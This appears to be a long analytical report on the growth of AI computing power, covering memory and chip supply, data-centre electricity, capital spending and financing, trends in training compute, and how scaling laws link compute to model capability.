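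Customers want more than twice as much memory as SK hynix can supply, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026). Some have asked for stacks of 8 memory dies instead of 12, so that the same number of dies will equip more accelerators. This eases the shortage of accelerators but can leave each one with less memory.

Order volumes probably overstate the shortage somewhat. Buyers who fear a shortage have a reason to order more than they need, and memory has a long history of gluts after shortages. SK hynix takes deposits to discourage over-ordering. To hedge, it will also build the shells of new fabs early but open the cleanrooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires.

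Memory prices have risen in any case, and SK hynix kept 80% of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit. Some of the recent growth in AI spending therefore comes from higher memory prices rather than more computing power. If this continues, performance per dollar will grow more slowly than 49% a year.

### Data centres and electricity

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. In August 2024 the record was equivalent to 80,000 H100s, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months since then. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These rates imply that computing power per watt at the largest sites grows about 1.4-fold each year.

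Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by then. Unless another company builds a larger site, that doubling time will soon lengthen to about 11 months.

*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that power demand from US data centres has grown 19% a year since 2000, compared with 2% for the grid. TechRadar confuses these growth rates with levels in its headline, *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. Data centres account for only about 5% of grid capacity, up from 0.1% in 2000. At that share, the yearly growth in their demand uses about half of the capacity the grid adds. If both rates continue, it will use all of the added capacity by about 2030.

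Shortages are already visible in some regions. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, again failed to secure enough generating capacity in its July 2026 auction, despite record prices. *Anatomy of a Delay* (mestes, 2026), a blog post on the PJM grid, describes how an emergency auction for new power plants had still not taken place in late October, though it was due by September. In Texas, the grid operator has kept approvals for large new data centre connections on hold since August.

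Many announced data centres will never be built, so forecasts vary with how many of them they include. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) counts 300 gigawatts (GW) of announced US capacity for 2027–2030 and expects 121 GW of it to be built. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports an estimate from the analytics firm Orennia that the November midterm elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk. Rystad Energy is much less worried, because only 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval, and it estimates that a new pause on permits in Texas would delay about 3 GW. Slow construction has a larger effect, already pushing nearly a third of the capacity Rystad Energy expects for 2027–28 past the planned year. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects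 face mounting obstacles*, blames shortages of skilled workers and equipment as well as local opposition.

Opposition could matter more for projects due around 2030. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) reports that limits on data centres won 44 of 45 local votes in November. Nieboer, of the energy analysis firm Enverus, notes that this may make the list of proposed projects longer, because a developer who needs five sites will now apply for extra ones as backups.

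Developers also have a strong incentive to pay extra to be sure of having power. Enverus estimates that a site with its chips delivered but no power loses $8.4–14.7 million per megawatt each year. According to Epoch AI, an Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost about $35 billion, or $32 million per megawatt. A year without power could therefore lose a quarter to nearly half of the cost of such a site. This is why companies buy their own gas turbines even where grid power would be cheaper. About half of the planned capacity in Texas is at sites that would generate at least some of their own electricity.

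### Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. For each of four constraints, the study projected the supply in 2030, estimated how much one developer could devote to a single training run of two to nine months, and converted the result into FLOP.

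| Constraint | Available in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in moving data between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The conclusion was that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the estimated compute for GPT-4, about the same ratio as between GPT-4 and GPT-2. Power would be the first limit, followed by chips.

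The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. The study expected chips to become four times more efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times longer. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Meta's power, or 6 gigawatts.

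The study expected US data centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with about 30 GW of it for AI. The largest developer might control a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run, which gives 8 GW, just enough for the 6 GW run.

Two years later, the estimates of total supply look too low. Rystad Energy expects about 177 GW of US data centre capacity by the end of 2029, roughly twice the study's central figure for 2030. Chip efficiency has also improved faster than the study assumed. Colossus 2 uses roughly a gigawatt for 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or less than 700 watts each, so efficiency has already risen about 2.5-fold, compared with the fourfold gain expected by 2030.

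The study's central estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training. Companies had sold about 20 million for all purposes by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them that year. If yearly sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will reach about 136 million by the end of 2027 and nearly 900 million by the end of 2029. Even if growth fell to 1.6-fold after 2026, the total would be about 330 million by the end of 2029, and a developer would need 30% of them to reach 100 million. That is a large share for one company, but it is within the study's 10–40% range.

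The assumption about sharing has held up less well. Epoch AI later estimated that training, experiments and inference each account for about a third of AI's power demand. If the largest developer could use only a third of its capacity for one training run, the 8 GW would fall to about 3.3 GW. Higher total supply could offset this, but the estimate depends heavily on how much computing power developers need to serve customers.

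The order of the constraints also looks doubtful, at least for now. Chips and memory are in short supply even after TSMC allows for limits on power. But Microsoft recently cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers of data centre capacity were late, so electricity and construction still matter. Different companies run into different limits, and a shortage of chips can hide a shortage of power until the chips arrive.

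A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 still looks physically possible. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 follow-up, reached a similar conclusion and listed investor sentiment, regulation and supply bottlenecks among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The original study did not settle whether anyone would pay for such a run.

### Whether longer lead times will slow growth

Epoch AI has also argued, using figures from mid-2025, that growth will slow because large projects take longer. Investors don't know what return to expect, so they will probably increase spending tenfold and see what the resulting models earn before deciding again, rather than increase it a thousandfold at once. Each tenfold increase also requires projects that take longer to build, first data centres and then power plants and fabs. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI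 had more than $15 billion of computing equipment, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would own or rent a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030, but the longer waits would delay this until about 2035.

The size of the effect is uncertain, since the same analysis elsewhere puts the extra wait at eight months, or possibly only four. Investors also don't have to wait for a finished project if revenue from existing models is rising quickly, as has happened since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI had expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects it to pass 3.7 million H100-equivalents two years earlier.

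So lead times have not yet slowed data centre construction as much as predicted. The argument applies better to fabs, because TSMC and SK hynix both reacted late to the boom, and the plants they are building now will relieve the shortages only from 2027 or 2028.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up their latest spending plans for the full year.

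| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown about 70% a year. Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but other companies buy AI chips too. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capital spending on AI will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

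The table gives the year in which AI spending would reach 2%, 5% and 10% of world output at different spending growth rates, as a simple projection of how long this can last. It assumes that AI spending is 0.9% of world output in 2026 and that world output grows 5% a year, including inflation. If spending grows 70% a year, for example, AI's share of the economy increases by a factor of 1.7 ÷ 1.05, or 1.62, every year. The last column combines each spending growth rate with the recent 49% yearly improvement in performance per dollar, and slightly overstates growth because it ignores inflation.

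| Growth in AI spending | 2% of world output | 5% | 10% | Yearly growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2028 | 2030 | 2031 | 2.5× |
| 40% | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 | 2.1× |
| 20% | 2032 | 2039 | 2045 | 1.8× |
| 5% (same as the economy) | Never | Never | Never | 1.6× |

Total world investment, including houses, roads and factories, is about a quarter of world output. AI spending at 10% of output would take up two-fifths of that investment. AI spending therefore can't keep growing by 70% a year beyond about 2030 unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Some people expect that to happen, but then the forecast of more computing power depends on AI that is already powerful enough to transform the economy.

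If AI spending grew only as fast as the economy, the computing power sold each year would still grow by about 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, a little under half the recent rate. Training compute has been growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so its growth would slow more, by a factor of about 3.6, if it had to follow chip sales. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, similarly predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

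A single developer can postpone this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 10–15% of the computing power in use, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world total has tripled each year. If the two companies started with 20% and both kept up OpenAI's pace, they would have 40% in two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world total. For the total to grow fourfold a year, AI spending would have to more than double every year.

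### Revenue and financing

AI revenue is growing faster than spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May. Amazon's cloud business grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so these figures can't simply be added together, and part of the cloud companies' growth is money that investors gave to the AI developers.

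Revenue also has to grow much more. If AI equipment lasts five years on average and capital spending holds steady at $1 trillion a year, owners eventually have to recover $1 trillion a year before paying for electricity and staff or making a profit. Anthropic's revenue, starting from $45 billion, would have to triple every year for almost three years, or double every year for four and a half, to reach that amount on its own. Other companies will earn part of it, but nothing close to this has happened before in any industry.

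Until recently, the largest companies could pay for all their investment with cash from their existing businesses. In the first nine months of 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated $402 billion in cash from their operations and spent $257 billion on capital investment. In the same months of 2026, they generated $498 billion and spent $497 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent over $66 billion in the same period of 2025, but they can make that saving only once.

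Further growth depends increasingly on outside money. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $45 billion more cash than they took in during the third quarter. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published their results. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Chip suppliers that help finance their customers stand to lose on both their sales and the financing if demand falls.

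Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to make capital investments of $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they will have, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Companies this profitable can probably borrow that much, but 2028 looks harder. If investment grew another 70% that year and operating cash kept growing at its recent 24%, the gap would widen to over $700 billion. Either AI revenue would have to rise fast enough to fill much of that gap, or lenders would have to accept far more risk than they do now.

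A financing squeeze would slow the growth of computing power but not stop it. If sales keep their recent pace through 2027 and spending then stays flat, better chips would still raise the computing power sold in 2028 by about half. The world's total would nearly double that year, from about 136 million H100-equivalents to 260 million.

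## How fast training compute has grown

The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can outpace chip sales for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips in a single training run and by letting runs last longer. They will probably reach the limits of both around the end of the decade.

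### Two ways to estimate a model's training compute

One of the two ways outsiders estimate training compute is to count operations. Training a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why the backward pass, which calculates the corrections, accounts for four of the six. For each layer, the backward pass calculates how the layer's parameters contributed to the error and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, which runs the token through the network.

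The rule is only approximate. The original 2017 transformer had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI counted layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸, mainly because about 60 million of the parameters are in lookup tables, which require no arithmetic. For mixture-of-experts models, the rule should count only the parameters active for each token, which can be far fewer than the total.

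The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) applied both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Image networks reuse each parameter many times per picture, so the count starts from operations per image:

- **Counting operations:** 1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 FLOP per step × 3 for the forward and backward passes ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
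- **Counting chips:** 2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 33% utilisation ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI did the same for four other systems. The table converts its results to FLOP.

| System | Counting operations | Counting chips | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 7.3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 |
| VGG (images) | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 |
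| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.8 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 1.4 |

The two methods' estimates never differ by more than a factor of 1.4, although OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of 2 to 3. The estimates based on chip counts assume 33% utilisation, or 50% for Deep Speech 2. Reported utilisation for large language models has ranged from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, so a wrong guess could change an estimate about twofold.

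Training compute is much harder to estimate for closed models. If a developer doesn't reveal the number format, that alone can make the estimate off by a factor of four. When almost nothing is public, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from test scores. It plots the scores of models whose compute is known and reads off how much compute a new model with a given score probably used. Such an estimate isn't evidence that more compute improves scores, because the method already assumes that. The estimate will also be wrong if the new model was trained with much better methods than the others.

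Random errors of this kind mostly average out in a trend fitted to dozens of models over many years. But if outsiders increasingly overestimated or underestimated the compute used to train the newest models, that would make the fitted growth rate too high or too low.

### Estimates of the trend since 2018

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing roughly tenfold a year. Compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled only about every two years before 2012.

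In 2018 the hardware for the largest training runs cost only a few million dollars, and OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that compute would soon stop doubling every 3.4 months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, replied within two months that such fast growth would soon make experiments unaffordable. Carey was right that the rate would not last. If it had continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used more than 10³¹ FLOP, about 50,000 times the largest estimate for any model released by then.

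By 2021 the trend seemed to have stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compared the training compute of 123 systems. They found that compute had doubled about every 21 months until 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that. They also found a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. These used about 100 times more compute than other models of the time, but their compute doubled only every ten months.

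On this account, OpenAI's trend looked so steep because it joined ordinary models from 2012 to unusually large ones from 2017, and growth later seemed to stall because the two models being compared were both in the large group. The explanation is plausible, but the large group contained only 16 models. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them out by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match, and they were not confident that the two groups were really distinct.

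Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold yearly growth has a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

### How the choice of models changes the result

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI calculated the trend for several groups of models. The table also includes the earlier studies and the current estimate. Its last column shows how much compute would grow in five years at each rate.

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
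|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known large runs (OpenAI) | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 200,000× |
| Very large models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 70× |
| All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 1,200× |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 4,200× |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo models | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 1,300× |
| Ten largest, with those models | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 390× |
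| All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 77,000× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0× | 3,100× |
| Five largest language models (Epoch AI) | Since 2020 | 5× | 3,100× |

Including two AlphaGo models reduces the estimated growth rate after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold, because they used so much compute for 2017 that later growth seems slow by comparison. Most of that compute went to simulating games. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out, which is reasonable for a forecast about language models. But developers now use more compute to let models learn from their own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did, so the exclusion is harder to defend for the future.

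Training compute for language models grew so quickly before 2020 because they started far behind the largest systems in other fields. Once they caught up, growth slowed to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that something similar may have happened to the whole field before 2018. Until about 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight GPUs, so they could increase compute quickly by using more existing hardware. After that they needed dedicated clusters.

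As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Growth of four- to fivefold a year gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4's estimated compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The growth rate came from data that included GPT-4, which makes the match less impressive. A forecaster in 2020 would have found growth of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the largest ones. Those rates give between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a ninefold range after less than three years.

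### How much of the growth comes from spending

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in compute, very close to the observed rate. Spending adds 0.54 orders of magnitude a year and performance per dollar adds 0.17, so about three quarters of the growth comes from spending.

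The close match is partly luck, because the price-performance series starts only in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020. Other cost estimates are lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counted only energy and the share of the hardware's value that each run used up, and found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found growth of about 3.1-fold a year for 2009–2022. If costs rose 2.4-fold a year while compute rose 4.2-fold, spending would account for about 60% of the growth in compute, and it accounts for more than half on any of these estimates.

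Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost around $500 million. If the cost of the most expensive training run grows 3.5-fold a year from there, it will reach about $21 billion in 2028 and over $260 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is roughly a quarter of what the world is spending on AI infrastructure in 2026.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI divides the growth since 2018 into physical causes.

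| Cause | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

These multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, below the 4.2-fold measured directly, because Epoch AI doesn't have all three figures for every model. Utilisation also seems to have improved by about 10% a year, but that estimate is based on only 22 models. The first two causes together increased the chip-hours in a run 2.6-fold a year, and developers have to pay for those hours. Only the third comes from better chips, and faster chips usually cost more too.

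### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Since 2020, the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Longer runs get more computation out of the same chips, but they commit a developer to chips and methods that are going out of date.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed release date, and has to decide when to start training. Each month of delay shortens the run but allows the developer to use better chips and algorithms. If these improve at a combined continuous rate *g*, then

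**Effective compute ∝ run length × e^(*g* × start date)**

This is highest when the run length is 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware delivers 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. Together these give a factor of 4.05 a year, so *g* is ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. In a longer run, the last month adds less than the developer would have gained by starting a month later.

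If the current trend continues, runs will reach this length in about May 2027. The 90% intervals are wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months for the best length and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date. Erben and colleagues estimate that leading runs lasted two to four months in 2025, which would imply that runs reach the best length between about 2027 and 2030.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by adding new chips during a run. If they could switch to the newest hardware at no cost, only progress in algorithms would matter, and the best run length would rise to about 11 months. That would postpone the limit by less than a year. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best run length, because developers would gain more by waiting to start.

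Once training runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute slows from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster. They may have to connect several sites to do so. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5, its largest model of early 2025. In an interview quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said this was because no single cluster had enough compute available.

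### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times more training compute than the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern. But it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier the same year.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to post-training. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers improve it with selected examples and with tasks, such as mathematics problems, where it tries many answers and learns from the successful ones. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training reasoning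 models then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that would have taken too long, because post-training a larger model requires more experiments and data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors to release something. Epoch is inferring this from outside the company, but the inference explains how a newer model could be better despite using less training compute.

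The saving can't be repeated for long. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. Any large increase in post-training after that would require a large increase in total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. There seems to be no public estimate for GPT-6 that would confirm this.

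The case also shows that the fivefold trend describes the largest models, which are not always the best. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Fivefold yearly growth over that period would have multiplied compute by more than 50. Some models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used more compute but did not clearly outperform smaller competitors.

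Grok 4 has the largest published estimate of training compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is 1,700 times the compute of GPT-3, which held the record just over five years earlier, so the record grew 4.3-fold a year. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, one in late 2026 should use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody outside the companies knows whether a run has reached that size, because Epoch AI has had little data on closed models since early 2025. The trend is well supported until about then and mostly extrapolated afterwards.

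### How developers divide their compute

The final run that produces a released model uses only a small part of a developer's compute. Developers also run smaller experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public.

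| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on a video model whose compute is uncertain. Without that model, its share would be about 12%. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works, but three companies are too few to tell.

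These figures cover only R&D, not inference for customers. Epoch AI inferred from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used about 5% of the company's compute.

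OpenAI could have made its final training runs much larger without acquiring more chips. At the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, 17 times as many as two years earlier. At 40% utilisation, those chips could have repeated the entire Grok 4 run in a little over eight days. But a company that used most of its chips for one run would have to stop serving customers and give up the experiments that make the run worthwhile.

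### When training compute runs into the world's supply

About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. A training run the size of Grok 4's would use 1% of that.

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 100% after log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 years, in mid-2032.

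The 2.5-fold rate is for quarterly chip sales. The total number of installed chips grew faster in 2025, about threefold, but its growth will slow toward 2.5-fold if sales keep growing at that rate. If the installed total instead kept growing threefold a year, the run's share would rise only 1.67-fold a year and take nine years to reach 100%.

No developer could use close to 100% of the world's compute, so the fivefold trend has to end sooner. Suppose the largest developer has 15% of the world's compute, the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI, and commits half of it to one run. That run would use 7.5% of the world's capacity, and on the fivefold trend the largest run would reach that share in late 2028. Extending the run from three months to nine would triple the available compute and move the date to mid-2030. Each doubling of the developer's share of the world's chips would add another year.

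After that, the largest run can grow no faster than the world's capacity. Epoch AI considered a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP possible by 2030. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's run, so growth would have to average only 3.3-fold a year from mid-2025 to mid-2030, and the fivefold trend wouldn't need to last that long. If capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, such a run would then take about 6% of the world's chips for three months.

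## How compute and better algorithms turn into capability

Training a language model with ten times more compute lowers its prediction errors by a modest and fairly predictable amount. Benchmark data suggest that it also lets the model complete tasks roughly four times as long. Better algorithms and training data have also reduced the compute needed to reach a given ability. Estimates of this reduction range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, and some of this progress happened only because compute was growing at the same time.

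### Scaling laws

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over a body of text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the loss to the size of the run. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the best-known form, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 along with a model called Chinchilla:

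**L = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ**

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from training on too little text. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are constants.

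Training compute is about 6*ND*, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model (higher *N*) and more text (higher *D*). With the best split, the reducible loss (everything above *E*) is proportional to compute raised to the power −*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*). The Chinchilla researchers estimated *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*) at 0.154. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got 0.093 with much smaller models and different text.

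Suppose a model has a loss of 2.4, of which 1.9 is irreducible. With the higher exponent, ten times more compute multiplies the reducible 0.5 by 10⁻⁰·¹⁵⁴, or 0.70, so the total loss falls to 2.25. The model's typical probability for the correct token rises from 9.1% to 10.5%. With the lower exponent, the loss falls only to 2.30. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times more compute with the higher exponent and about 1,700 times more with the lower one. If compute grows fivefold a year, the first increase takes just under three years and the second a little over four and a half.

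### When text runs short

These figures are based on the assumption that developers can always find more text. If *a* and *b* are equal, the best split increases model size and text in proportion to the square root of compute, so fivefold yearly growth in compute requires 2.2 times as much text each year. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run that Epoch AI considered possible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, more than 50 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

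The next table continues the example with equal exponents. In the last column, the developer has no new text and puts all the extra compute into a larger model.

| Training compute | Reducible loss if text grows too | Reducible loss if text is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10× | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 100× | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1,000× | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.25 |

Without enough text, the first tenfold increase in compute still improves the model nearly as much as before. After three tenfold increases, the developer has used 1,000 times more compute for an improvement that would have taken only 43 times more with enough text.

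Developers can train on the same text several times, but each pass helps less. *Synthetic data powering pretraining*, a set of 2026 talk slides, reports that going beyond about two passes hurts mixture-of-experts models even more than dense ones. In mixture-of-experts models, the need for text grows with total parameters, not just active ones. Companies also train models on far more text than the Chinchilla balance recommends, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts the excess at up to 100-fold.

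The main alternatives to human-written text are synthetic text, which other models write, and tasks that models practise on. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect, and concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but not stop it. How far synthetic text can replace human text in the largest training runs is still unclear, since the laboratories that know the most publish little about it.

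### From lower loss to new abilities

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have nothing to do with any given skill. Loss can therefore fall smoothly from one model to the next while scores on one kind of task stay near zero for years and then climb quickly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this pattern with a simple model, which they fitted to the scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks:

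**Score = σ(slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))**

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods at several sizes, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units of capability.

On a benchmark with a slope of 5, a model whose capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty scores 0.7%. Successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 4%, then 24%, then 69%, although each adds the same amount of capability. To predict the jump, a forecaster would need to know the benchmark's difficulty, which is hardest to estimate for tasks that no model can yet do. Ho and colleagues think their own difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

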